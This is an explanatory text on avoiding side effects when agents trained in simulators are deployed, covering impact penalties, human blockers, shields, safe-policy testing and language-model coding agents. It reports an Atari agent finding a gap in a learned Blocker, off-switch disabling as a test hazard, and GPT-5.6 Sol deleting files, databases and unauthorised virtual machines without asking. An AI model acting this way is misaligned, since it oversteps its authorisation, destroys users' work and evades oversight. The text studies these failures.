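| Relative reachability, inaction | high | high | 0 |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | high | high | high |

With the wrong baseline, the penalty caused harm that an agent with no penalty mostly avoided. The high scores also depend on a favourable choice of λ. For each penalty and world, the researchers tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on a measure that already included the side effect. Designers who don't know what the side effect will be can't tune λ this way.

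A stepwise inaction baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an agent driving a car, where the least disruptive action might be to take its hands off the wheel. Similarly, if the warehouse robot is moving towards a worker at two metres per second and doing nothing means coasting, the baseline includes the collision, so the robot receives no penalty for it.

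### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, which is a million pairs in a world with only a thousand states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a small set of auxiliary goals, each a reward function that may have nothing to do with the agent's job. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect under goal i after act a in state s, and let ∅ be the act of doing nothing. The penalty is

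Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the agent learns from

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). The method is called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could earn 10 and 8 from them after doing nothing, but only 4 and 8 after breaking a vase. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 18, so breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by a third of λ. Neither goal has to be about vases. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random and found that five were enough in one of their test worlds. They argue that a big change, such as wrecking a machine, affects the value of so many goals that a few random ones will probably include some of those affected.

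The penalty also applies when the agent becomes better at an auxiliary goal. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing a rescue, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An agent that planned ahead with AUP passed all five tests. An agent with relative reachability and the inaction baseline passed three, and one with no penalty passed two. The researchers expect that relative reachability would also pass all five with AUP's baseline and a penalty for gains, so the result mainly supports those two choices.

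A large penalty can also stop the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing from any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, λ, so finishing was worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this value was negative, and the agent never finished.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley designed SafeLife to be harder. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and earns reward for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn no reward and are fragile, so a careless agent destroys them. To score side effects, the benchmark compares the green cells at the end with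 those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents with AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a neural network that had learned to compress views of the grid into one number. The table compares the results with those of PPO without a penalty.

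| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create patterns | higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells nearby | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | about equal | about 75% |

The AUP agent did less damage in every task and lost reward in only one, a better balance of safety and reward than most cost limits achieved in Safety Gym. An agent trained with a simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting grid, did less damage than the AUP agent in two of the three tasks without random growth. With random growth, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, because it was penalized for changes that it mostly hadn't caused.

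Turner and colleagues trained and tested these agents on the same eight levels. When they used more levels in one of the tasks, side effects tended to increase, although even the worst AUP setting did less damage than PPO. The main experiments gradually raised λ, which sets the size of the penalty, to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether.

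### Changes that the penalty misses

An impact penalty works only on changes that appear in the agent's representation of the world. If the robot on the ring had no sensor for the vase, it would have ten states, one for each square. It could reach all of them whether the vase was whole or broken, so the penalty for breaking it would be zero.

AUP learns from simulated experience how much each action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals, so it can't learn that breaking a vase matters if the simulator has no vases. Inverse reward design can, at least in principle, make an agent wary of things that were absent from training, but it treats whatever happened in training as acceptable. An impact penalty can discourage a harm that is in the simulator but missing from the reward. The theorem on incomplete rewards also concerns this kind of omission.

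Blocking the fire exit is that kind of harm, but the impact penalty does not cover it either. The robot can always drive away, so parking there puts no state out of reach. Under stepwise inaction, staying parked counts as doing nothing, which never incurs a penalty. The people inside lose an option, but relative reachability and AUP measure what the robot can still do. Turner and colleagues suggest using auxiliary goals related to the agent's work, such as handling vases or keeping a floor clean. Even with an auxiliary goal of carrying bins out through the fire exit, parking there would incur only a small penalty, because the robot could move aside in a second or two.

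Most of this evidence comes from gridworlds, and none of the experiments above involved a physical robot. On a larger scale, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, and it raises λ after each observed harm and lowers it after safe acts.

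## Checks and safeguards when the policy leaves the simulator

The designers can also accept that the trained policy has gaps and add checks in the warehouse. Each check needs some knowledge of the hazard. A person watching the robot only has to recognize danger in time, while a rule that stops the robot in unfamiliar situations needs examples of safe behaviour. A shield needs a model of how the harm happens, and a statistical test before deployment needs a way to measure it.

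### A person who can block an act

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues put a person between a learning agent and its environment. The person sees every action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The person decides case by case what counts as catastrophic, so nobody has to define it in advance. A neural network, the *Blocker*, learns from these decisions and takes over once it imitates the person well enough.

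The researchers tested this on three Atari games, which they slowed down so that a person could keep up. Two of them watched the first four and a half hours of training. In Pong, they kept the agent's paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders they blocked shots at the agent's own barriers. In Road Runner, they tried to stop the agent from losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in each game. With oversight there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

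Other agents received the penalty, but nothing stopped them from carrying out the act. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe could never pay. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped completely. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe per episode:

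| How the agent chose its acts | Still learning | Learning switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable act | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent's attempts at catastrophic acts came mainly from continued learning. After it had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic act kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting that starts once the penalties stop. A company that wants to rely on penalties from the simulator therefore has a good reason to freeze the policy before deployment.

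Another reason comes from the game Road Runner. If the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. Freezing a policy stops it from searching for such gaps in the Blocker's coverage, though it can still run into one.

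### The cost of watching

The paper estimates the time a person has to spend as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person needed about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. Examples were this frequent because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year.

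As with an agent that has already learned to avoid catastrophes, the better a policy was trained in a simulator, the longer the overseer waits for an action to block. Saunders and colleagues suggest training a separate agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes. If one in ten of its observations were catastrophic, collecting the 120 examples would take 16 minutes. But that agent would learn to seek only the catastrophes that the simulator contains.

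Another suggestion is to let the person supervising the agent take breaks while it is far from danger. The program that calls the person back would then have to detect every new kind of catastrophe. In the 2018 blind-spot study, an agent that asked for help selectively still made many serious mistakes.

In these experiments, an overseer could prevent every catastrophe by intervening at the last moment. But an overseer who notices the warehouse robot sliding on oil is too late to prevent an accident. The overseer also has to be paying attention, which the operator of the Uber car in Tempe was not.

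Saunders and colleagues considered whether training in simulation would make such safeguards unnecessary. They thought this would require advances in simulation, and that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks because people change their strategy in response to a machine. They also called the tasks that involve people "the most safety-critical", so if they are right, simulators are least reliable for the tasks where safety matters most.

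The GIGAFLOW driving policy weakens this argument somewhat, since it trained only among copies of itself and still handled other teams' benchmarks, although those were also simulators. The argument is strongest where people adapt to the robot. Workers who see it stop for them every day may begin to step out in front of it, and a simulator built from recordings made before the robot arrived would not include that behavior.

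### Stopping when the examples run out

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that stops by itself. The agent learns by imitation rather than from rewards, using two sets of records from the same expert. The records from the training environment include what the expert observed and did, but those from the new environment include only the states the expert passed through, like dashcam footage without the steering commands.

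Suppose an operator steers a camera-equipped warehouse robot and always slows down for people, and everyone in the recordings wears a yellow vest. A policy that slows down for people and one that slows down for yellow vests both fit the recordings, so the recordings can't show which is right. When a visitor without a vest walks in, the two policies give different commands, so the robot stops.

The method, called SeqRejectron, turns this into an algorithm:

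1. Collect all the policies under consideration that match every demonstration.
2. Choose one of them to control the robot.
3. Choose a small set of the others as *validators*, using the recordings from the new environment.
4. Let the robot act as long as every validator would do the same, and stop at the first disagreement.

The validators have to disagree with the robot before it departs from what the expert would do, but nobody knows which of the matching policies is the expert's. If 19 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same group of policies, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the robot, so the challenger disagrees before all 19 validators at most 5% of the time. Goel and colleagues use this to prove that a small random set of validators can protect against every policy in the group at once. The size of the set doesn't depend on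 how many policies there are or how long the robot works.

The amount of data needed depends on the number of policies. If there are about 22,000 to choose from, then with one choice of settings, 57,000 demonstrations and 57,000 recordings from the new environment are enough to guarantee at 95% confidence that the robot stops on at most 5% of runs under training conditions, and that its expected cost before stopping in the new environment exceeds the expert's by at most a quarter of the maximum cost of a run. Neural networks with a million 32-bit weights form a far larger class, for which the same calculation would require more than a hundred billion demonstrations. Halving the errors takes about four times as much data if the expert always does the same thing in the same state. If the expert's actions vary, it takes eight times as many demonstrations in the hardest cases.

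This guarantee can cover hazards that nobody listed. The algorithm never observes any costs, so the bound holds for every cost that depends on the recorded states and actions. For example, if the operator never parked in front of the fire exit, the bound limits the robot's extra cost from parking there, even if no designer thought of that hazard. The robot may still park there if the operator did.

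The method can't protect against the raised forks, which no validator can detect. It also counts costs only until the robot stops, so the theorem's guarantee still holds if the robot stops in front of the fire exit and blocks it. Goel and colleagues partly address this with a second guarantee that also covers costs after the robot stops and the expert takes over.

### Shields and fallback controllers

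A *shield* sits between the policy and the motors. It uses a model of the robot to check each action the policy proposes, and allows the action only if a simple fallback controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. For the warehouse robot, the fallback could be full braking.

Suppose the shield checks ten times a second and the robot moves at two metres per second. The robot will cover 20 centimetres before the next check, and on dry concrete it then needs another 34 to stop. The shield therefore lets it continue at full speed only if the nearest obstacle is at least 54 centimetres away. If the robot can stop safely at the start, and the shield allows only actions after which it still can, the robot will always be able to stop safely. Engineers can prove this without knowing anything about the policy, which may be a neural network too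 complicated to analyse.

The proof holds only if the shield's model is accurate. On oil, the robot needs 1.36 metres to stop. If it starts to brake 54 centimetres from a worker, it still hits her at about 1.5 metres per second. The designers could assume oil everywhere and make the shield intervene at 1.56 metres, but the robot would then slow down for every obstacle, even on a dry floor. The shield also relies on the scanner, which doesn't detect the forks. And it checks only for collisions, so the fire exit needs a separate rule.

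The fallback also relies on assumptions that can be wrong, as when Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Braking is a good fallback for a slow robot on a flat floor, but a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall.

Hand-written shields suit hazards with simple geometry. Saunders and colleagues argue that these shields don't scale to complex settings, where accidents are too varied to program a check for each one. Their Blocker is in effect a shield that learned from examples instead of using a model, and it missed some dangerous actions in Road Runner.

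### A cautious policy as the fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that uses a whole policy as its fallback. This *prior policy* comes from a simulator or old recordings and is cautious but slow. SOOPER learns a better policy on the real machine and returns control to the prior policy whenever the new one might exceed the cost limit.

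At each step, the program adds the cost incurred so far in the run to a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come. The forecast assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and follows the prior policy from then on. If the sum is below the limit, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the robot takes the prior policy's action.

The forecast comes from several neural networks that predict what the robot will do next. Where they disagree, the program adds a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 4 and the networks forecast another 5. Ignoring discounting, the total is 9, so the robot takes the action. If disagreement adds 2, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. SPiDR also penalizes disagreement, but it compares simulators rather than networks that keep learning from real data.

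The new policy learns in imagined runs generated by the same networks. An imagined run ends wherever the prior policy would take over in reality, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid such moments if it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting states in which the networks disagree, because real data from those states reduces the uncertainty. As the uncertainty shrinks, the prior policy has to take over less often.

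Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The program controlled the car 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. Across five repetitions, the policy ended with roughly twice the reward of its simulator-trained prior, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. The cost also stayed within the limit when the team repeated the experiment with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

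SOOPER also met the limit in five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those the prior was trained on, and it performed at least as well as any competing algorithm that stayed safe. In another test, the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within its limits even though the priors had not been trained with such errors.

In a Safety Gym navigation task with a smaller goal than the prior policy had trained on, the researchers compared SOOPER with a hand-written fallback that braked the robot whenever it intervened. Both met the limit, but the robot that braked learned more slowly. A robot gathers more useful experience when a prior policy keeps it moving towards the goal than when it is stopped.

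The safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the limit. It requires a prior policy that is safe in every world the designers consider possible, and whose cost from any state is no higher than the best safe policy's. It also requires the networks' uncertainty to be accurate and small changes in the state to have small effects. The edge of an oil patch violates the last condition, because grip changes abruptly within a few centimetres. If no sensor detects the oil, the networks will also make the same wrong prediction with high confidence until the first slide. In the race car experiment, the cost function included the tyres and the edge of the arena from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how SOOPER handles a harm missing from the cost function.

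### Testing a policy before it acts

The race car could try out new behaviour on the real track, but a company may want evidence that a new policy is safe before it controls anything. Dejavu, a method that Tangri and Calliess published as a preprint in November 2026, gets this evidence from the policy already in use. This *incumbent* policy, which must be safe, keeps working in the real environment, and its runs are recorded while a *candidate* trains in the simulator. The method then uses the recorded runs to determine whether the candidate may replace the incumbent.

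The method that makes this possible is *importance weighting*. Suppose the incumbent brakes late at 20% of crossings and early at 80%, and the candidate would brake late at 40% and early at 60%. Late braking has an average cost of 0.1 and early braking 0.01. The candidate would brake late twice as often, so each recorded case of late braking gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each case of early braking gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted average is

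0.2 × 2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.046

This is exactly what the candidate's average cost would be, although the candidate has never driven. The incumbent's is 0.028.

Reweighting the incumbent policy's recorded runs to evaluate a candidate policy partly answers Mobileye's objection that a simulator tested with one policy may be wrong about the next. The method works only if the incumbent sometimes takes the actions the candidate would take, because the recorded runs contain no evidence about actions the incumbent never takes.

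Weights multiply from step to step, so ten late stops in a row would have a combined weight of 1,024, and a few such runs would dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the combined weight, at about 2.7 in their experiments, and penalize the candidate during training for departing too far from the incumbent. Their proof assumes that no run reaches the cap.

### Betting against the cost limit

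An average from a limited number of runs could be low by luck, so the test needs an upper bound on the candidate's true cost. Dejavu gets it from an imaginary bet. The program starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the cost of each run will be lower than the limit. Costs are rescaled so that the highest possible value is 1. After a run with cost Y, the capital changes by the factor

1 + λ(m − Y)

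where m is the limit and λ the size of the bet. If the candidate's true average cost is m or more, the bet has no advantage, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, a capital of 20 is therefore good evidence that the true cost is below the limit. With m = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each run without any cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and 62 such runs in a row are enough. The guarantee holds however often the program looks at the result, so it can stop collecting data as soon as the candidate passes.

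Realistic settings need more data because the possible costs are much larger than the limit. In one of the benchmarks, even a candidate with no cost in any recorded run would need about 430 runs of 1,000 steps to pass its first test.

### An error allowance for endless updates

A company that keeps improving its policy will run this test again and again. If each test has a 1% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the bound on the total risk reaches 100% after a hundred tests and guarantees nothing. Dejavu instead fixes a total allowance α for the whole life of the system and releases it in shrinking shares:

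α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20, …

These fractions add up to exactly α, however many tests there are.

Each share covers all the tests against one incumbent. The experiments used a total of 0.075, and the first incumbent's share is 0.0375. Dejavu assigns half of that share, 0.01875, to the first candidate and keeps the rest in reserve. If the first candidate fails, the second is tested on the same recorded runs with an allowance of 0.0094, and a third candidate would get 0.0031. If the first candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent, and its unused allowance carries over. The next candidate gets 0.01875 plus two-thirds of the second share, or about 0.027.

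The company can carry the allowance over after a candidate passes because the guarantee concerns only whether it ever deploys an unsafe policy. If the candidate was safe, no error occurred and the allowance remains available. If it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and further errors don't change that. The size of the reserve depends on past results, so frequent refusals leave more for later candidates. After a long series of approvals, the allowance per test approaches about 65% of α.

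The first policy also needs a test, which has its own allowance of 0.025. Together, the allowances keep the chance that the company ever deploys an unsafe policy at or below 10%.

### What Dejavu did on three benchmarks

The experiments also simulated the real environment, using different settings from the simulator in which the candidates trained. Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the simulators too optimistic.

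| Benchmark | What had a cost | Simulator's error | Cost limit | "Real" steps used | Weight kept under the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | Motors too weak | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | Entering a hazard zone | Motors too weak, no delay | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | Moves succeed 50% of the time, not 30–40% | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

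Over 20 repetitions, Dejavu stayed within its allowed error rate on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI, an older test of the same kind, was safe but rarely improved its policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. SPiDR was safe but earned less than Dejavu. The researchers chose SPiDR's penalty using trial runs in each "real" environment and did not include those runs in its data count.

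Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm a 10% limit. By the rule of three, even 20 repetitions without an unsafe policy would show only that the rate of unsafe policies is below about 15%.

The last column of the table is a bigger concern. The proof requires that the weights never hit the cap, which would give a value of 1. All three values are lower, so strictly speaking the guarantee didn't apply to these experiments. The cap can only make a candidate look safer than it is. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step, as the average of 0.80 suggests for HalfCheetahVelocity, the hidden cost could in theory be as high as 20, four times the limit. Separate measurements of the deployed policies showed nothing close to that, but a company could make such measurements only after deployment.

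The method also needs a lot of data. At ten steps a second, one robot would take 11 days of continuous work to collect 9.57 million steps, though a large fleet could collect them in an afternoon. It is harder for a fleet to meet the method's other conditions, which require the runs to be independent, start in the same way and take place in an environment that doesn't change. Warehouse environments do change, for example when they fill up before holidays or when workers change their habits around robots.

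The quality of the simulator affects only how many candidates pass and how much data they need. A candidate trained without oil can still pass if it copes with the oil in the recorded runs, and it should fail if its late braking causes too many collisions there. The recordings must include enough oil to test this. The test also needs a detector for every harm in the real warehouse. Without a detector for a blocked fire exit, a candidate that parks in front of the exit all day would pass.

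### Returning incidents to the simulator

Eventually someone complains about the fire exit, or a robot slides on oil and hits a rack. Adding a penalty alone fixes only the fire exit problem, because the simulator also doesn't model oil and the robot has no sensor that can detect the forks.

The retrained policy then needs a new test, and the old recordings may still be useful for it. If the company logged each robot's position, it can calculate how long each one stood in front of the exit and add that to the recorded costs. But the incumbent policy itself may turn out to exceed the new limit. Dejavu then has no safe policy to start from, and the company has to keep the robots away from the exit by other means, such as a virtual wall.

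Dejavu's proof holds only if the candidate has not learned from the recorded runs that will test it. If engineers change the simulator because of an accident in those runs, the candidate has learned from them indirectly, so the proof no longer applies. Deleting the run with the accident would make things worse, because the remaining record would show too few accidents. The straightforward solution is to start a new record of the incumbent's runs after the change.

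Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows how hard it is to tell whether a correction has worked. The public accounts describe the company's recalls and restrictions, but not what it changed in its simulators. Eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November 2026, or one every four to five days. At that rate, the company would need about two weeks without an incident to be 95% confident that a correction had helped at all, and about 20 weeks to be confident of a tenfold improvement. Three more incidents on 9 November suggest that they come in clusters, perhaps because several cars meet the same closure. If so, a few weeks without an incident would be even weaker evidence of improvement.

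## Language-model agents trained in simulated computer environments

Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also work as agents that edit files, run commands and operate other software. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning in simulated computer environments. If the warehouse company used one to maintain its robot-scheduling software, the agent could delete a month of delivery records in under a second, and its training may have given it no reason to avoid that.

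### A real computer with nothing at stake

In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that the dynamics of a training environment needn't be physical. For a language-model agent, they can be the logic of a website or the responses of an outside service. The agent acts by writing text, which other software executes as a command.

Developers usually build such an environment from a few standard parts. A *sandbox* is a computer, often a virtual one, isolated from other machines. *Mock tools* imitate outside services. For example, a mock payment system might report success without moving any money. A *simulated user*, normally a second language model, gives instructions or changes files while the agent works. A *grader* scores the result automatically, typically by running tests for a programming task. OpenAI trained its 2025 model GPT-5-Codex on real-world coding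 tasks, where the model could run tests repeatedly until its code passed.

A sandbox can reproduce the effects of an agent's actions more accurately than any robot simulator. A command that deletes a folder in a sandbox does exactly what it would do on an employee's laptop, whereas a simulated oil patch only approximates a real one. But nobody loses anything when the sandbox folder is deleted, because it belongs to no one and the developers create a fresh copy for the next run. A grader that only runs tests won't detect the deletion unless the tests need the missing files.

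The sandbox can stay in place after training as a shield. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes sandboxes that by default block network access and prevent the agent from editing files outside the user's project. Users can let commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI at first gave the cloud version no network access, but users wanted it for tasks such as installing missing software, and they can now choose which sites the agent may reach. Each such permission can connect the agent to something its training environment didn't contain.

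### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

A harmless-sounding request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to permanently delete files that exist nowhere else. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits the user had made while the models were working. For instance, an employee might correct a robot's speed limit in a file that the agent is also changing. If the agent sees a line it didn't write and restores the old version, the correction is lost.

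To discourage this, OpenAI added a "user model" to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.3-Codex. The user model made conflicting edits during the agent's runs, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI also changed the instructions in its command-line tool so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

A reward for leaving the edits alone works like a penalty for reverting them. If the reward is b, the agent receives

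b − b · (1 if it reverts the edits, 0 if it doesn't)

The first b is the same whatever the agent does, so only the penalty affects its choice. Suppose passing the tests is worth 1, and reverting the user's edits raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%. The agent then does better by leaving the edits alone only if b is above 0.3. The card doesn't give the size of the actual reward.

The two versions are equivalent only if every run contains an edit. If the simulated user made its edits after fifty steps, an agent could work slowly until then to collect the reward, whereas a penalty would give it a reason to finish before the edits.

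A program can easily list every file that changed during a run, but it can't determine which changes a user would mind. This design solves that problem by having the simulated user make the edits, which gives the grader an exact list of what the agent has to protect. The list doesn't cover anything else on the disk, so the agent could delete last month's delivery records and still get the reward.

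### Scores on two kinds of test

OpenAI tests whether its models preserve a user's changes and avoid accidental destruction. In harder tests, the agent works for a long time in a folder where a simulated user's work is mixed with its own, then has to undo only its own changes. The table combines scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The best possible score is 1.

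| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Long runs: undid its own work perfectly | Long runs: preserved the user's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, trained with the simulated user, did much better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on both measures of the second. Learning to protect an edit that gets in the way of a task apparently didn't teach it to recognize the same user's work during a cleanup. OpenAI then trained later models on long runs with simulated user work to protect, and their scores rose sharply. This resembles how the warehouse designers added a penalty after each complaint. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the tables give no margins of error, so the changes may not all come from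 this training.

thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomes the rise to 88% but points out that the remaining 12% is still a reason for caution. It isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, because the test deliberately creates conflicts. The same commentary observes that a small handful of commands cause most of the serious trouble. A shield that asked for confirmation before those commands would therefore be useful, although it would miss a deletion inside a longer program.

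OpenAI's earlier tests had included extra instructions to be careful. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained its next models to avoid overwriting data even when those instructions were absent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same table. Both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also requires the agent to complete its task.

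The stricter measure matters because an agent could avoid every destructive action by doing nothing. Dividing the two scores gives the share of runs without destructive actions that also succeeded, which was 50% for GPT-5.5 and 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smallest model, Luna, did worse on both measures, scoring 0.73 for avoidance and 0.32 on the stricter one. In most of the Safety Gym results the less capable agent was safer, but that wasn't the case among these models.

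### Deletions on real computers

Within a week of GPT-5.6's release, some users reported that it had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained that this most often happened when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the agent tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* adds that developers had seen the model delete entire production databases.

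Deleting the home folder gained the agent nothing, so it wasn't a shortcut to a higher score. GPT-5.6's mistake may have come from a habit that did no harm in training, though this is a guess. The home folder of a disposable sandbox holds nothing anyone needs, and a careless command there doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless it breaks the task. Whatever the cause, the sandbox would have protected these users even though the policy was unsafe.

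OpenAI reported an internal case that is harder to explain as a slip. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines may have been lost.

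OpenAI attributes such behaviour to a mix of eagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes that actions are "allowed unless they’re explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Users of such an agent must therefore think of each hazard in advance, as the designers had to in the simulator.

### A language model as the simulator

OpenAI also used simulation to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in use. It took recorded sessions of its staff working with coding agents, cut each one off partway and let the new model continue. But the new model might issue commands that were not in the original session, and running them for real could change or destroy something.

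A second language model therefore simulated the computer. It had the exact state of the code at that moment, a database of recorded commands and responses, read-only connections to outside data, and the original session. When the agent issued a command, this *tool simulator* wrote the response.

OpenAI tested the simulator's realism by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of sessions, one original and one simulated, and asking which was real. It chose the simulated one 42% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulated sessions were close to the originals but detectably different. Like other overall measures of realism, this test can miss a rare but serious error. The judge may also share the simulator's gaps in knowledge, since both are language models.

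The predictions had some success, however. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. Few of the robot simulators described earlier were checked so directly against real-world behavior. OpenAI emphasizes that the absolute rates were low and that its staff use the model differently from outside customers.

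### Typos, tools, timeouts and fees

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who study the reliability of language-model agents are rediscovering problems that roboticists already know. It proposes sorting these problems by the four parts of the decision process that robotics surveys use. The table follows this scheme and adds a last column with an example of harm for each part.

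| Part | Typical training environment | Real use | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Clean requests in English | Typos, other languages, irrelevant text, faulty speech transcripts | The agent misreads which folder to delete |
| Action | A few clearly different tools | Many tools with overlapping functions | It changes the live database instead of the test copy |
| Transition | Tools that respond at once and always work | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data | It repeats a payment that had already gone through |
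| Reward | A score for correct results | Delays, fees and other operating costs | It runs up a large bill |

For the warehouse robot, a fault in carrying out an action could count as part of the dynamics. A separate entry for such faults is more useful for software agents, because installing a new tool can suddenly change which actions they can take.

Liu and colleagues quantify one observation gap with figures from an earlier study of requests in several languages. The study's tools required inputs in a fixed form, usually English. When users wrote in Chinese, models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but copied a Chinese word into a field that needed an English one. The table shows the share of requests with an error.

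| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

These errors are functional failures rather than harms, because a tool that rejects a malformed request does no damage. But they show how misleading a test in the training conditions can be. GPT-5 ranked fourth of the five models in English and first in Chinese, so a company that chose the best model in English would have chosen one with a much higher error rate for its Chinese-speaking staff. A language's rarity online does not fully explain the errors, since all five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, which is far more common in such models' training text.

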